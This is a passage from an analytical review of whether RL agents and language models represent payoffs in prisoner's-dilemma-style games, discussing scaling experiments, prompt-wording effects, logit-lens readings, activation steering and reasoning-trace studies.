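| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

The experimenter would first check whether the trained network switches near these points, including for combinations of T and P that were not used in training. If it doesn't, there is little reason to look for a representation of the payoffs inside it.

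The best time to probe is after the practice rounds and before the network learns δ. If δ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, either opening move could still be correct in every game, so a probe that recovers P can't simply be reading a decision. The network might store only the threshold, (T−R)/(T−P), instead of the payoffs. One test is to compare a game where T = 5 and P = 1 with one where T = 4 and P = 2, keeping R = 3 in both. Both games have a threshold of 0.5, so the best move is the same at every δ. If a probe can tell them apart, the network has kept more than the threshold.

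The network might have kept this information without needing it, so the experiment needs a control. A second network could go through the same practice rounds but then always face a co-player that defects. Its best move would be to defect whatever T and P are, so it wouldn't need their values. This second network resembles the Overcooked agent that couldn't influence its partner, except that here the experimenter dictates the practice moves, so the probes can't get the answer from the networks' own choices. If the probes did equally well on both networks, their accuracy would be little evidence that the first one uses payoffs.

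The last step is to edit the stored value of P before the network receives δ. In a game where T = 5 and P = 1, the table predicts that raising the stored value to 2 should make the network defect if δ is 0.6 but still cooperate if δ is 0.8. In a game where P is 2 and δ is 0.6, lowering the stored value below 1.67 should switch the network from defecting to cooperating. Edits of the same size in random directions should not move the switching point in this way.

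If the raised value of P made the agent defect at δ = 0.6, the agent would earn less than by cooperating, and the wrong value would explain the loss. If the edit had no effect, the network might hold a second copy of P or use only the threshold. The experimenter would have to check for both possibilities before concluding that the network doesn't represent payoffs.

A positive result would show that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that represents payoffs when its task requires it. It wouldn't show that agents trained on a single payoff table do the same, and most experiments on learned cooperation use such agents. The co-player in this design also never learns. To study agents that learn to cooperate with each other, researchers could repeat the training of Weis and colleagues with a new payoff table for each game, then apply the same probes and edits.

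The co-player's payoffs would be harder to study. If an agent can infer them only from the co-player's moves, a probe that seems to detect those payoffs may be detecting the co-player's strategy instead. The experimenter could avoid this by choosing the moves in the practice rounds and showing the agent both players' rewards, so that the co-player's payoffs vary while its behaviour stays the same.

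## Do language models respond to the payoffs or to the wording of the game?

A language model reads the payoffs in its prompt, so researchers can change one number, keep every other word the same, and start a new game in which the model has no memory of the last one. They can also keep the numbers and change the story, the language or a single sentence. If a model's choices follow the payoffs, changing the numbers should affect those choices in the ways game theory describes, while rewording the prompt should have no effect as long as the game and the goal stay the same.

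Models differ in how much weight they give to the game rather than its framing (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) and in how readily they retaliate (Akata and colleagues, 2025), according to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). Newer models also behave differently from older ones. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a single-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o, from 2024, mixed cooperation and defection, while the eight newer models defected almost every time.

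### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han and colleagues had models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, stated the number of rounds and included an instruction to keep one's total penalty low. The payoffs were penalties of 0 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating alone. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. They ran 40 games for each combination of six models, ten multipliers and five languages, for a total of 12,000 games.

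All six models changed their behaviour with the multiplier by more than chance would explain. In theory, the multiplier should have no effect, because it changes only the units. Selfish players who reason backwards from the last round should defect at every scale. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves at four of the ten multipliers, and the gap between the highest and lowest percentages across all ten.

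| Model | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 7.2 |

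The largest changes came at multipliers below 1, where the penalties became small decimals. Multiplying the original penalties by ten moved no model by more than 7 points.

The effect also depended on the prompt's language. Grok's cooperation ranged from 14% to 100% in English, but only from 39% to 77% in Chinese. Claude's cooperation varied most in French, from 33% to 65%. These differences may not come from language itself, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but then asked the model to maximise a reward.

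Rescaling the payoffs can affect an agent that uses them sensibly but noisily, but its cooperation rate should move steadily in one direction as the payoffs grow. Grok's rate instead rose and fell, from 63% of moves at a multiplier of 0.5 to 91% at 2, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. Scale also matters in simulated populations whose members copy more successful players, because larger payoffs strengthen selection. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, the share of always-defect rose from 27% to nearly 100% as the multiplier increased. The five language models in their main analysis, taken together, moved in the opposite direction.

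Much of the effect was already present in the opening round, when a model had seen only the prompt. Grok's cooperation in that round varied by 76 points across the multipliers. The researchers also compared each ten-move record with four standard strategies. As the multiplier rose from 0.01 to 1,000, the share of Grok's games that most resembled always-defect fell from 67% to 9%, and the share that most resembled always-cooperate rose from 18% to 79%. GPT-5.4 Nano changed in the same direction but by less, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite became less like always-cooperate.

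These labels are only rough descriptions. Of the records that most resembled tit-for-tat, 95% didn't exactly match any of the four strategies. In all five main models, a player's next move depended more on its own last move than on the co-player's, which is the reverse of what tit-for-tat requires.

Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated in 7% of moves as a "cooperative" player and 80% as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues suggest that the story may be the cause, since a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the interrogator. Claude and Gemini 3.5 cooperated more as "cooperative" players than as "selfish" ones when at least one penalty was above 1, but less when none was. For Claude, the "cooperative" label raised cooperation by 21 points at the larger scales and lowered it by 22 at the smaller ones, even though the scales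 differed only in their units.

The study doesn't identify the cause of the scale effect. Models may process small decimals differently, but a small check with Gemini 3.5 counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Writing the same penalties with an extra decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 point, while moving from a multiplier of 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10 points.

### Changing the length of the game and the cost of cooperating

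Multiplying the payoffs tests whether a model ignores an irrelevant change. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) examines changes that should affect a model's choices. The prompt called the actions L and R and avoided the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma. It gave the outcome of the previous round and asked for the next move. The researchers asked each model 50 times about the first round and 50 times about each of the four possible outcomes, to estimate the five probabilities that define a strategy with one-round memory.

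With the standard payoffs and a game of "several rounds", the models mostly gave cooperative strategies. GPT-4o gave grim trigger, and Llama gave a strategy resembling generous tit-for-tat. Claude gave Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the co-player defected. Forgiver differs from win-stay lose-shift only in that it cooperates after a round in which it defected and the co-player cooperated.

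Pal and colleagues then varied the continuation probability δ by adding a sentence that gave the chance of the game ending after each round. In another set of prompts, they used the payoffs R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, so that a player always got x more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player did. Finally, they had the models play ten rounds against one another, with and without being told that the tenth would be the last.

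| Model | δ falls from 0.99 to 0.5 | Cost x rises from 0 to 10 | Exactly ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver throughout | Forgiver up to 9, tit-for-tat at 10 | Always cooperates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Less cooperation at the start and after mutual cooperation | Win-stay lose-shift, then a grim trigger wary of opening with cooperation | Always cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Between grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, with no steady trend | Win-stay lose-shift, then grim trigger | Always cooperates |
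| GPT-5 | Less cooperation after exploiting and after mutual defection | Forgiver, then close to always-defect | Defects only in the last round |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grim trigger throughout | Always-cooperate at 0, then less cooperation after mutual defection, unevenly | Always cooperates |

A sensible strategy should become less forgiving as δ falls. Gemini and GPT-5 moved in this direction. Claude didn't, although it had reason to, because at δ = 0.5 a player that always defects against Forgiver does better than one that cooperates. The defector receives 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which is worth about 7.3, compared with 6 for cooperating.

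Llama used a more generous strategy when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", but switched to grim trigger when the prompt gave a chance of the game ending, even a chance of 1%. It then used grim trigger at every δ tested. It had no need to change, because even the lowest value, 0.5, is high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Only a lower value could have shown whether Llama took the number into account.

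Moving in the right direction also didn't mean reaching an equilibrium. Gemini's and GPT-5's strategies weren't equilibria at any of the four values of δ, while Llama's was an equilibrium at all four.

The models responded more clearly to x, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating. In a long game, a player that always defects against Forgiver or win-stay lose-shift alternates between 10 + x and x, an average of 5 + x. This exceeds the 10 from mutual cooperation once x is above 5. Against grim trigger, the defector's average falls towards x, which is below 10 in every dilemma tested. GPT-4o therefore responded well to rising x when it switched from win-stay lose-shift to grim trigger, and its strategy remained both cooperative and an equilibrium at most values of x. Claude still chose Forgiver at x = 9, where a permanent defector would average 14.

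When the game had a known last round, only GPT-5 defected in it. The other four models cooperated, although defecting in that round gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does. No model defected earlier, so none followed backward induction to its conclusion. GPT-5 had no reason to defect earlier against the other four models. If it had also defected in round nine, a co-player that retaliates would have left it with payoffs of 5 and then 1, instead of 3 and then 5.

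### Adding a sentence

Pal and colleagues also added one of nine sentences to the original prompt without changing the payoffs. Some of these sentences changed the model's goal. All five models switched to something close to always-defect when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, and four switched to always-cooperate when told to "be a saint". A model that follows such an instruction may still be using the payoffs correctly to pursue the new goal.

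The original prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points, but adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always. When both players defect, each gets 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating, so this is a poor way to maximise points in a long game. GPT-5 kept a version of win-stay lose-shift and Llama chose grim trigger, so these two models still cooperated with copies of themselves. The instruction "Play like a pro" didn't mention points or the other player, but it changed Claude's strategy from Forgiver to win-stay lose-shift and Llama's from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger.

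### Making cooperation pay in a single round

If a model defects in a one-round game because of the payoffs, it should cooperate when the payoffs favor cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six recent models and four social dilemmas. All the models, reasoning or not, defected in the plain one-round games. The researchers then let players repeat the game, see each other's reputations, delegate to a mediator or agree on payments by contract. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at producing cooperation. Repetition worked much less well when co-players varied. The models usually gave their own gain as at least part of the reason for their decisions.

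Suppose a contract in the study's prisoner's dilemma (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0) requires a lone defector to transfer 2 points to the cooperator. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the co-player does, so a selfish player should cooperate. But the contract also adds language about agreement to the prompt, which could encourage cooperation by itself. Reducing the transfer to 0.5 points would separate the effect of the incentives from that of the wording. The text would be almost identical, but defecting would still earn more, so a model that follows its incentives should defect.

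Kundu and colleagues varied both the payoffs and the wording in a one-round dilemma with the same four payoffs. They told each model how similar its co-player's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. Suppose this means that the co-player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason like this, since its choice doesn't cause the co-player's. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

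The researchers then tested changes to the payoffs in five of the models. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which only changes the units, made no clear difference. They also increased the benefit that a cooperator gives its co-player by 3 or 7 points, which should lower the switching point from 50% to 20% or about 10%. With this change, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated almost every time once similarity reached a threshold between 10% and 30%, which is roughly the right response to the new incentives.

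This conflicts less than it may seem with Han and colleagues' scaling results. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers for each decision, too few to detect shifts as small as those Han and colleagues found between multipliers of 1 and 10, and they didn't test penalties below 1. Their models also reasoned in writing before they chose. In Han and colleagues' study, one model's 40,000 moves took about 80,000 output tokens (word fragments), or two per move, which left no room for a written calculation. But written reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 3 Flash showed much the same pattern when it had to answer without reasoning first. More reasoning mainly made its switch to cooperation sharper.

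A model could use the payoffs well and still be affected by the wording. When the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar (20% different instead of 80% similar, for example), Gemini's behaviour hardly changed, but Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%.

### Sensitivity, correctness and cooperation

These studies measure whether a model's play changes with the payoffs or the length of the game, whether it plays well under the new conditions, and whether it cooperates. These measures are easy to confuse, and the table shows how their results differ.

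| Model and change | Did its play change? | Was its play right for the new conditions? | Did it cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, all penalties multiplied | Yes | No, the change of units should have had no effect | 27–91% of moves |
| GPT-4o, higher cost of cooperating | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, higher cost of cooperating | Only when the cost equalled the benefit | Only at low costs | Yes |
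| Llama 3.3 70B, lower δ | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini, higher benefit of cooperating | No | Yes, if its choice is no evidence about the co-player's | No |

A high cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the payoffs, and a model that gives the same response when the payoffs change may still be using them. In one answer, GPT-5.4 mini compared payoffs of 3 with 2 and 1 with 0, and concluded that defection was better both times. Raising the benefit of cooperation left both differences at 1, so the same reasoning gave the same answer.

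### Do models simply recognise the game?

A model could also give GPT-5.4 mini's answer without comparing payoffs, by recognising the prisoner's dilemma from its training text and repeating the usual advice. Neutral names for the actions don't fully rule this out, because the prompts of Pal and colleagues kept the well-known payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and their models produced strategies that have names in the literature.

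Kundu and colleagues found more direct evidence of recall when they replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes. A ranking doesn't determine how similar the players must be for cooperation to be the better choice. This switching point is 50% if R is 2, but 20% if R is 5 and T is 6, even though the outcomes are in the same order. The models still gave much the same pattern of answers as with numbers, but cooperated less often around the switching point. Their written reasoning showed that they had filled in payoffs of their own, usually the standard ones for a prisoner's dilemma or a rescaled version of them.

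So models do draw on what they remember about the game. They need the numbers in the prompt if they remember a method, but not if they remember only a named strategy or the answer "defect". Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower levels of similarity when the benefit of cooperation rose, which recalling an answer can't explain. These models must have used the new payoffs, even if they learned the method from a textbook.

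Pal and colleagues asked the models for strategies that depend on the last two rounds, which researchers have studied much less than one-round strategies. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave cooperative strategies that were equilibria. Gemini and Llama gave strategies that were not equilibria and did not guarantee a payoff at least as high as the co-player's. The successes are weak evidence against recall, because a model could have extended a familiar one-round strategy.

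A sharper test would keep the prisoner's dilemma story but change the payoffs so that cooperation is better whatever the co-player does, for example with R = 3, T = 2, S = 1 and P = 0. A model that repeats the usual advice to defect would score one point less than if it cooperated. Researchers can also keep the incentives and remove the familiar cues, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do with renamed actions and random games.

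The models' written reasoning gives some evidence that they respond to the payoffs. At 40% similarity, Qwen 3.5 27B used the payoffs in the prompt to calculate that cooperating was worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting was worth 1, found the switching point of 50%, and defected. But a correct figure can come from a formula that wouldn't work in other games. Gemini 3 Flash calculated the switching point in one answer as (T−R)/(T−P), the formula for grim trigger in a repeated game, and in another as (3−2)/(3−2+1−0), which appears to be (T−R)/(T−R+P−S). Both equal 0.5 here. With T = 6 and R = 5, the repeated-game formula gives the correct 0.2, but the other still gives 0.5. Gemini's choices did shift when the benefit rose, which is better evidence that it used the payoffs properly than either formula is.

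The calculations also depend on assumptions that the payoffs don't determine. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, and cooperated. The 1.4 assumes that a co-player who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. On that assumption, cooperating has the higher value only above 75% similarity, not 50%. In another answer to the same prompt, Claude argued that two rational players would both see that defection was dominant, and it defected. The numbers were the same both times, so Claude's choice depended on which argument it used. A model may even favour an action before it writes anything and then write an argument for it, and the text alone can't rule this out.

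## What happens inside a language model as it decides whether to cooperate?

A model may settle on an action before it writes any reasoning, so some researchers look for the decision in its activations. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) traced the decision through the layers of three models playing the prisoner's dilemma. They conclude that the models first lean towards defection, and that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" then trigger a process that pushes them towards cooperation. If this is right, a model could work out which action the payoffs favour and still choose the other one.

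Four open models first played 50 rounds against copies of themselves with the standard payoffs. The prompt included the name of the game, an instruction to each model to maximise its own total, and a statement that mutual defection is the equilibrium. When the models had to answer in one word, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while the smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

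Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat constant cooperation as a failure to play the Nash equilibrium. That is correct for a single round, but their prompt mentions "many rounds" without giving a number. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when a game has no known end, so the larger models' cooperation could be sensible play that involves no override.

### Reading the decision at every layer

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, to estimate what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the probabilities of the two actions and rescaled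 them to add up to 100%.

The main readings came from 50 prompts with invented histories of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players always defected. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of cooperating stayed below 50% for the first 24 of 32 layers, rose to 95% near the end and fell to 39% in the last layer. In Llama-3-70B, it also rose late but fell much less afterwards. In Qwen2.5-72B, it dropped as low as 13% in the middle layers before it jumped. The table compares these readings with how often the models cooperated in real games. The last column is approximate because it converts a measure of distance from mutual defection into a cooperation rate.

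| Model | Highest late reading | Final reading | Cooperation in play, one-word answers | Cooperation in play, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 59% | 100% | 15% |

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's table, Llama-3-70B has the highest final reading but the lowest cooperation rate when the models reason first. They nevertheless say that the final readings rank the models in the same order as their cooperation in that setting. They seem to have misread their distance measure, on which 0 means mutual defection, because they describe Llama-3-70B's score of 0 as full cooperation. The readings fit the one-word games better, but only because they separate Llama-3-8B from the two larger models.

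The readings also conflict with how the larger models behave after a run of defections. When a larger model played one-word games against Llama-3-8B, both soon defected almost all the time. The lens prompts contained only defections, yet Llama-3-70B's final reading was 82% cooperation. These prompts included a request for reasoning and lacked the formatting that marks turns in a chat, so the model may have processed them differently from a real game.

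### Does the early lean come from the payoffs?

The early readings may favour defection even if the early layers haven't compared any payoffs. Every history in the prompts repeats "Defect" for both players, and a model trained to continue text may be inclined to repeat it. Early layers may also store information in a different form from the last layer, in which case applying the final conversion to them gives inaccurate readings.

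Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt one step at a time to find out what the pattern depends on. They removed first the sentence about the equilibrium and then the name of the game. Next they replaced every payoff x with 2x + 1, and finally they renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the first player's cooperation rate in one-word games.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
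|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name for the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Renaming the actions without changing the payoffs cut cooperation to about half or less.

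Renaming the actions also changed the probabilities read from Llama-3-8B's layers. In all four versions with the usual words, the probability of cooperating rose to between 93% and 95% in the late layers, then ended between 36% and 39%. With "Circle" and "Square", the probability of the cooperative action peaked at 99% in layer 8 and then declined to 15%, with no late rise. If the model were calculating from the payoffs, it should have favoured the same action under either name.

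In six more games with neutral names, the shape of the curve depended on which name came first in the list of actions. The curve peaked early and then declined when "Circle" came first, and rose late when "Square" did. The final reading gave a probability of 85% to 93% to whichever action the history had repeated, so Llama-3-8B was mostly continuing that pattern.

The curve also does not predict Llama-3-8B's behaviour. When the model always chose its most likely answer, removing the name of the game raised its cooperation rate from 2% to 100%, while the readings stayed much the same. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the model's defection depends on recognising the named game, not on computing with the payoffs.

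### Is the ability suppressed or missing?

They nevertheless say that the models are capable of equilibrium play and that a circuit triggered by words suppresses it. If so, the models should play equilibria when those words are removed. They tested this with 48 games that had random whole-number payoffs, neutral action names and a range of equilibrium structures. The frequencies of the two players' actions came close to a single-round equilibrium in 42% of the games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. When the models always gave their most likely answer, these figures rose to 54%, 27%, 46% and 4%.

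Qwen2.5-72B is the best case for a hidden ability. It cooperated in at most 1% of rounds in each of the six random games that were social dilemmas. In one of these, cooperating always lowered the first player's score by 1 point and raised the second player's by at least 2. Qwen2.5-72B never cooperated there, while Llama-3-8B did so in 95% of rounds. But Qwen2.5-72B still cooperated 47% of the time in the ordinary dilemma with renamed actions, so neutral words don't reliably lead it to defect. None of the models came near equilibrium in the twelve games where both players have to randomise.

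These results favour a simpler account, in which the familiar words make cooperation more likely and most of the models have no general method for finding an equilibrium. In an earlier test, the late rise was even stronger in the version of Llama-3-8B without instruction training, where it reached about 99% and did not fall again. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the association comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they present this as an interpretation, not a result.

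### Steering and clamping

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tried to control the decision. They took the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts at layer 22 of Llama-3-8B and subtracted one from the other, which gives a direction v of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the residual stream h:

h → h + αv.

Clamping instead sets the amount of v in the stream to a fixed value c, whatever it was before:

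h → h + (c − h · v)v.

They steered at three layers and at every token. With α = −5, the probability of defecting rose from 61% to more than 99%, and with α = 15, the probability of cooperating reached 97%. The model's text deteriorated at α = 10 and collapsed into repetition at α = 20. Clamping changed only the final position at layer 22 and left the text fluent. As they raised c from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, the probability of cooperating rose at every step, from 0% to 92.5%.

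The direction clearly affects the answer, but it may not be special, and the method used to find it did not find it again on new prompts. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the three new directions were almost identical to each other and almost at right angles to the original. Clamping the new directions to 30 gave cooperation rates of only 8%, 51% and 21%.

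A further problem is that two of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's three random directions also changed how often the model cooperated. Clamping them to −30 raised cooperation to 79% and 86%, and clamping them to 30 lowered it to 11% and 4%. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so the second can be reversed, and it then controls the decision nearly as strongly as the original direction. They report only the end points for random directions, so cooperation may not change as smoothly in between.

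The original direction doesn't seem to represent cooperation in general either, because adding it in the stag hunt moved Llama-3-8B towards hare, the uncooperative choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that this result also makes it unlikely that the direction only encodes the word "Defect".

They learned less from trying to read information from the activations. A probe identified the co-player's past behaviour perfectly at every layer, but this was easy because the two kinds of history were so different. An earlier version of the study also reported that a probe could read the equilibrium action, but they withdrew this result because the data had come from two versions of their code. In the new data, Llama-3-8B favoured "Defect" on all 100 prompts, so a probe would have nothing to distinguish. They also redid a test meant to remove attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information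 between tokens, because the original code had removed nothing. In the corrected test, removing the five heads that attended most to the co-player's moves changed the answer by only 4 percentage points.

The study meets none of the three criteria for a representation of payoffs. The researchers did not decode a payoff, change a stored payoff, or trace a mistake to an incorrectly stored payoff. Clamping shows that the decision depends on something in the activations at layer 22, but this could be a preference for one of the two words.

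### Steering towards altruism and sacrifice

A direction built from data outside the game avoids some of these problems. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, using 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as giving to charity and helping colleagues. They instructed the model to answer selflessly or self-interestedly, then subtracted the average activations for the self-interested answers from those for the selfless ones.

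Adding this direction made the model more generous in games that were not used to construct the direction. In the dictator game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, the average gift rose from $15 to $55. The model also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting the direction had weaker effects, and large subtractions even increased some gifts. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations.

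The altruism direction also changed how the model explained itself. In a game about making up for an earlier loss, the word "payoff" appeared 2.5 times per answer with the direction subtracted, 1.5 times without steering and 0.06 times with it added. A model's explanations can differ from its choices, so these counts don't show that altruism makes the model ignore payoffs. When steered with a similar direction for forgiveness, the model sent less money to a partner who had betrayed it, even though another language model rated its answers as more forgiving.

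Steering might change how much weight the model gives to its co-player's payoff, or it might just make the word "Cooperate" more likely. Varying the payoffs could distinguish these. Suppose a model adds λ times the co-player's payoff to its own and expects the co-player to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ and defecting is worth 5, so the model should cooperate once λ passes 2/3. If R rises to 4, the threshold falls to 1/4, so a model that weighs payoffs should need less steering. Sun and Zhang kept each game's payoffs fixed. Their direction affects behaviour, but they didn't test whether the model represents payoffs, so the study meets none of the three demands for payoffs.

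Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for directions in a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic, and a researcher can steer the model by adding or subtracting one. The game was a prisoner's dilemma about investments, in which "green" meant cooperating and "blue" meant defecting. Chojnacki gave the models all 64 possible histories of three rounds and measured the probability of defecting in the fourth.

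| Feature | Model | Defection when subtracted | Defection when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sacrifice" | Gemma-2B | 69% | 22% |
| The word "green" | Gemma-2B | 95% | 23% |
| "Trust" | Gemma-2B | 47% | 50% |
| "Environment" | Gemma 2-2B | 84% | 34% |

The sacrifice feature also responds to texts about hope, victims and opposition to violence, so it may not represent a moral motive for cooperating. The feature for the word "green", which is only the name of an action, had a larger effect, and the feature for trust had almost none. The environment feature may also have had its effect through that word, since writing about the environment often uses "green". Chojnacki tested 2,339 features in Gemma-2B and picked out notable ones, so some would probably have had large effects whatever they meant.

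A simple check would be to swap the two colours, as in the earlier name-swapping test. Another feature, for good and bad faith in Llama-3-8B, changed defection by 28 points, but the article and its appendix give opposite directions for the change. As with the altruism vector, none of this meets any of the demands for showing that a model represents payoffs, because the payoffs stayed at $7, $5, $3 and $0 throughout.

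### Beliefs about the co-player come first

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can follow its decision from sentence to sentence as well as from layer to layer. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, with 50 games each against always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that chose at random. The prompt gave the standard payoffs, the history of the previous ten rounds and a 70% chance of another round, but not the name of the game or the co-player's strategy.

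The researchers cut each piece of reasoning off after every sentence and asked the model, in multiple-choice form, which strategy its co-player was using and what the model itself would do. They took the answers from the probabilities the model gave each option. The belief about the co-player usually settled well before the choice. It reached its final value at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against always-defect, 40% against always-cooperate and 88% against tit-for-tat, while the choice settled only at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice better than changes in the choice predicted later changes in belief. This order may partly come from how the model writes, since it tends to discuss its co-player first and its own move last.

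The researchers also removed one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. Most of the reasoning had three parts: reviewing the history, forming and checking a hypothesis about the co-player, and calculating the expected payoff. When the history was ambiguous, the review took up more of the text and the calculation came closer to the end.

The next table compares the model's answers before it wrote anything with its answers after it finished reasoning. The best action is the game-theoretically optimal one against the co-player's actual strategy.

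| Co-player | Strategy identified, before → after | Probability of best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always-defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Against always-defect, the model could already identify its co-player's strategy before reasoning, but it gave defection a probability of only 34%. Reasoning raised this probability to 94% while hardly changing its belief about the strategy, so reasoning must have contributed something else, plausibly a comparison of payoffs. The games against always-cooperate also suggest that the model compares payoffs. A model that merely reciprocated would keep cooperating with such a partner, but this one learned to defect, which earns 5 points instead of 3.

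Both results could also arise if the model had learned from its training text the advice to defect against an unconditional cooperator. The study never changed the payoffs to see whether the advice changed with them.

The model's success against the random player is even weaker evidence. This player cooperates half the time regardless of what the model does, so defecting is always best. Defecting earns an average of 3 points a round, while cooperating earns 1.5. The model identified this player only 26% of the time but still chose well because it tended to defect when uncertain, though always defecting would have scored even better.

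This tendency hurt the model against tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.7, cooperating with tit-for-tat throughout is worth 10 points and defecting throughout is worth about 7.3. But after a few mutual defections, the recent history looks the same as a game against always-defect, and the model often concluded that it was playing against always-defect. In 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended up misidentifying the co-player's strategy, it had considered the right one more likely at some earlier point. The mistaken belief helps explain the defections. This comes close to meeting the third demand for a representation of the co-player's strategy, although the researchers did not correct the belief to see whether the choice changed.

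### Do payoffs in the text count as represented?

Suppose the model writes that cooperating will earn 1.5 points on average and defecting will earn 3, and then defects. The sentence carries information about payoffs, and the model takes it as input each time it produces a new token. If either figure were wrong, the model might make a worse choice because of it. By the standards set out earlier, such a sentence can be a representation, just as a shopper's written budget can.

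The network might only be copying numbers from the prompt into familiar phrases, so we should be clear about which system has the representation. The network and its text together could represent the expected payoffs while the model is reasoning, even if no activation represents them in the same way. But this would not explain the choices of a model that has to answer in one word, as in the games of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos.

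A representation of the payoffs also has to guide the choice. Removing sentences from the reasoning showed that some parts influence later ones, and the choice remained open until almost the end. This is evidence that the reasoning isn't only a justification for a decision already made. For payoffs in the text, the study therefore meets the first demand and gives some support for the second. To test the third, a researcher could change the written payoff for defecting from 3 to 1 in a game against the random player and let the model continue. If the model then cooperated, the wrong figure would explain the mistake. If it defected anyway, it might have detected the error, or it might not have been using the figure.

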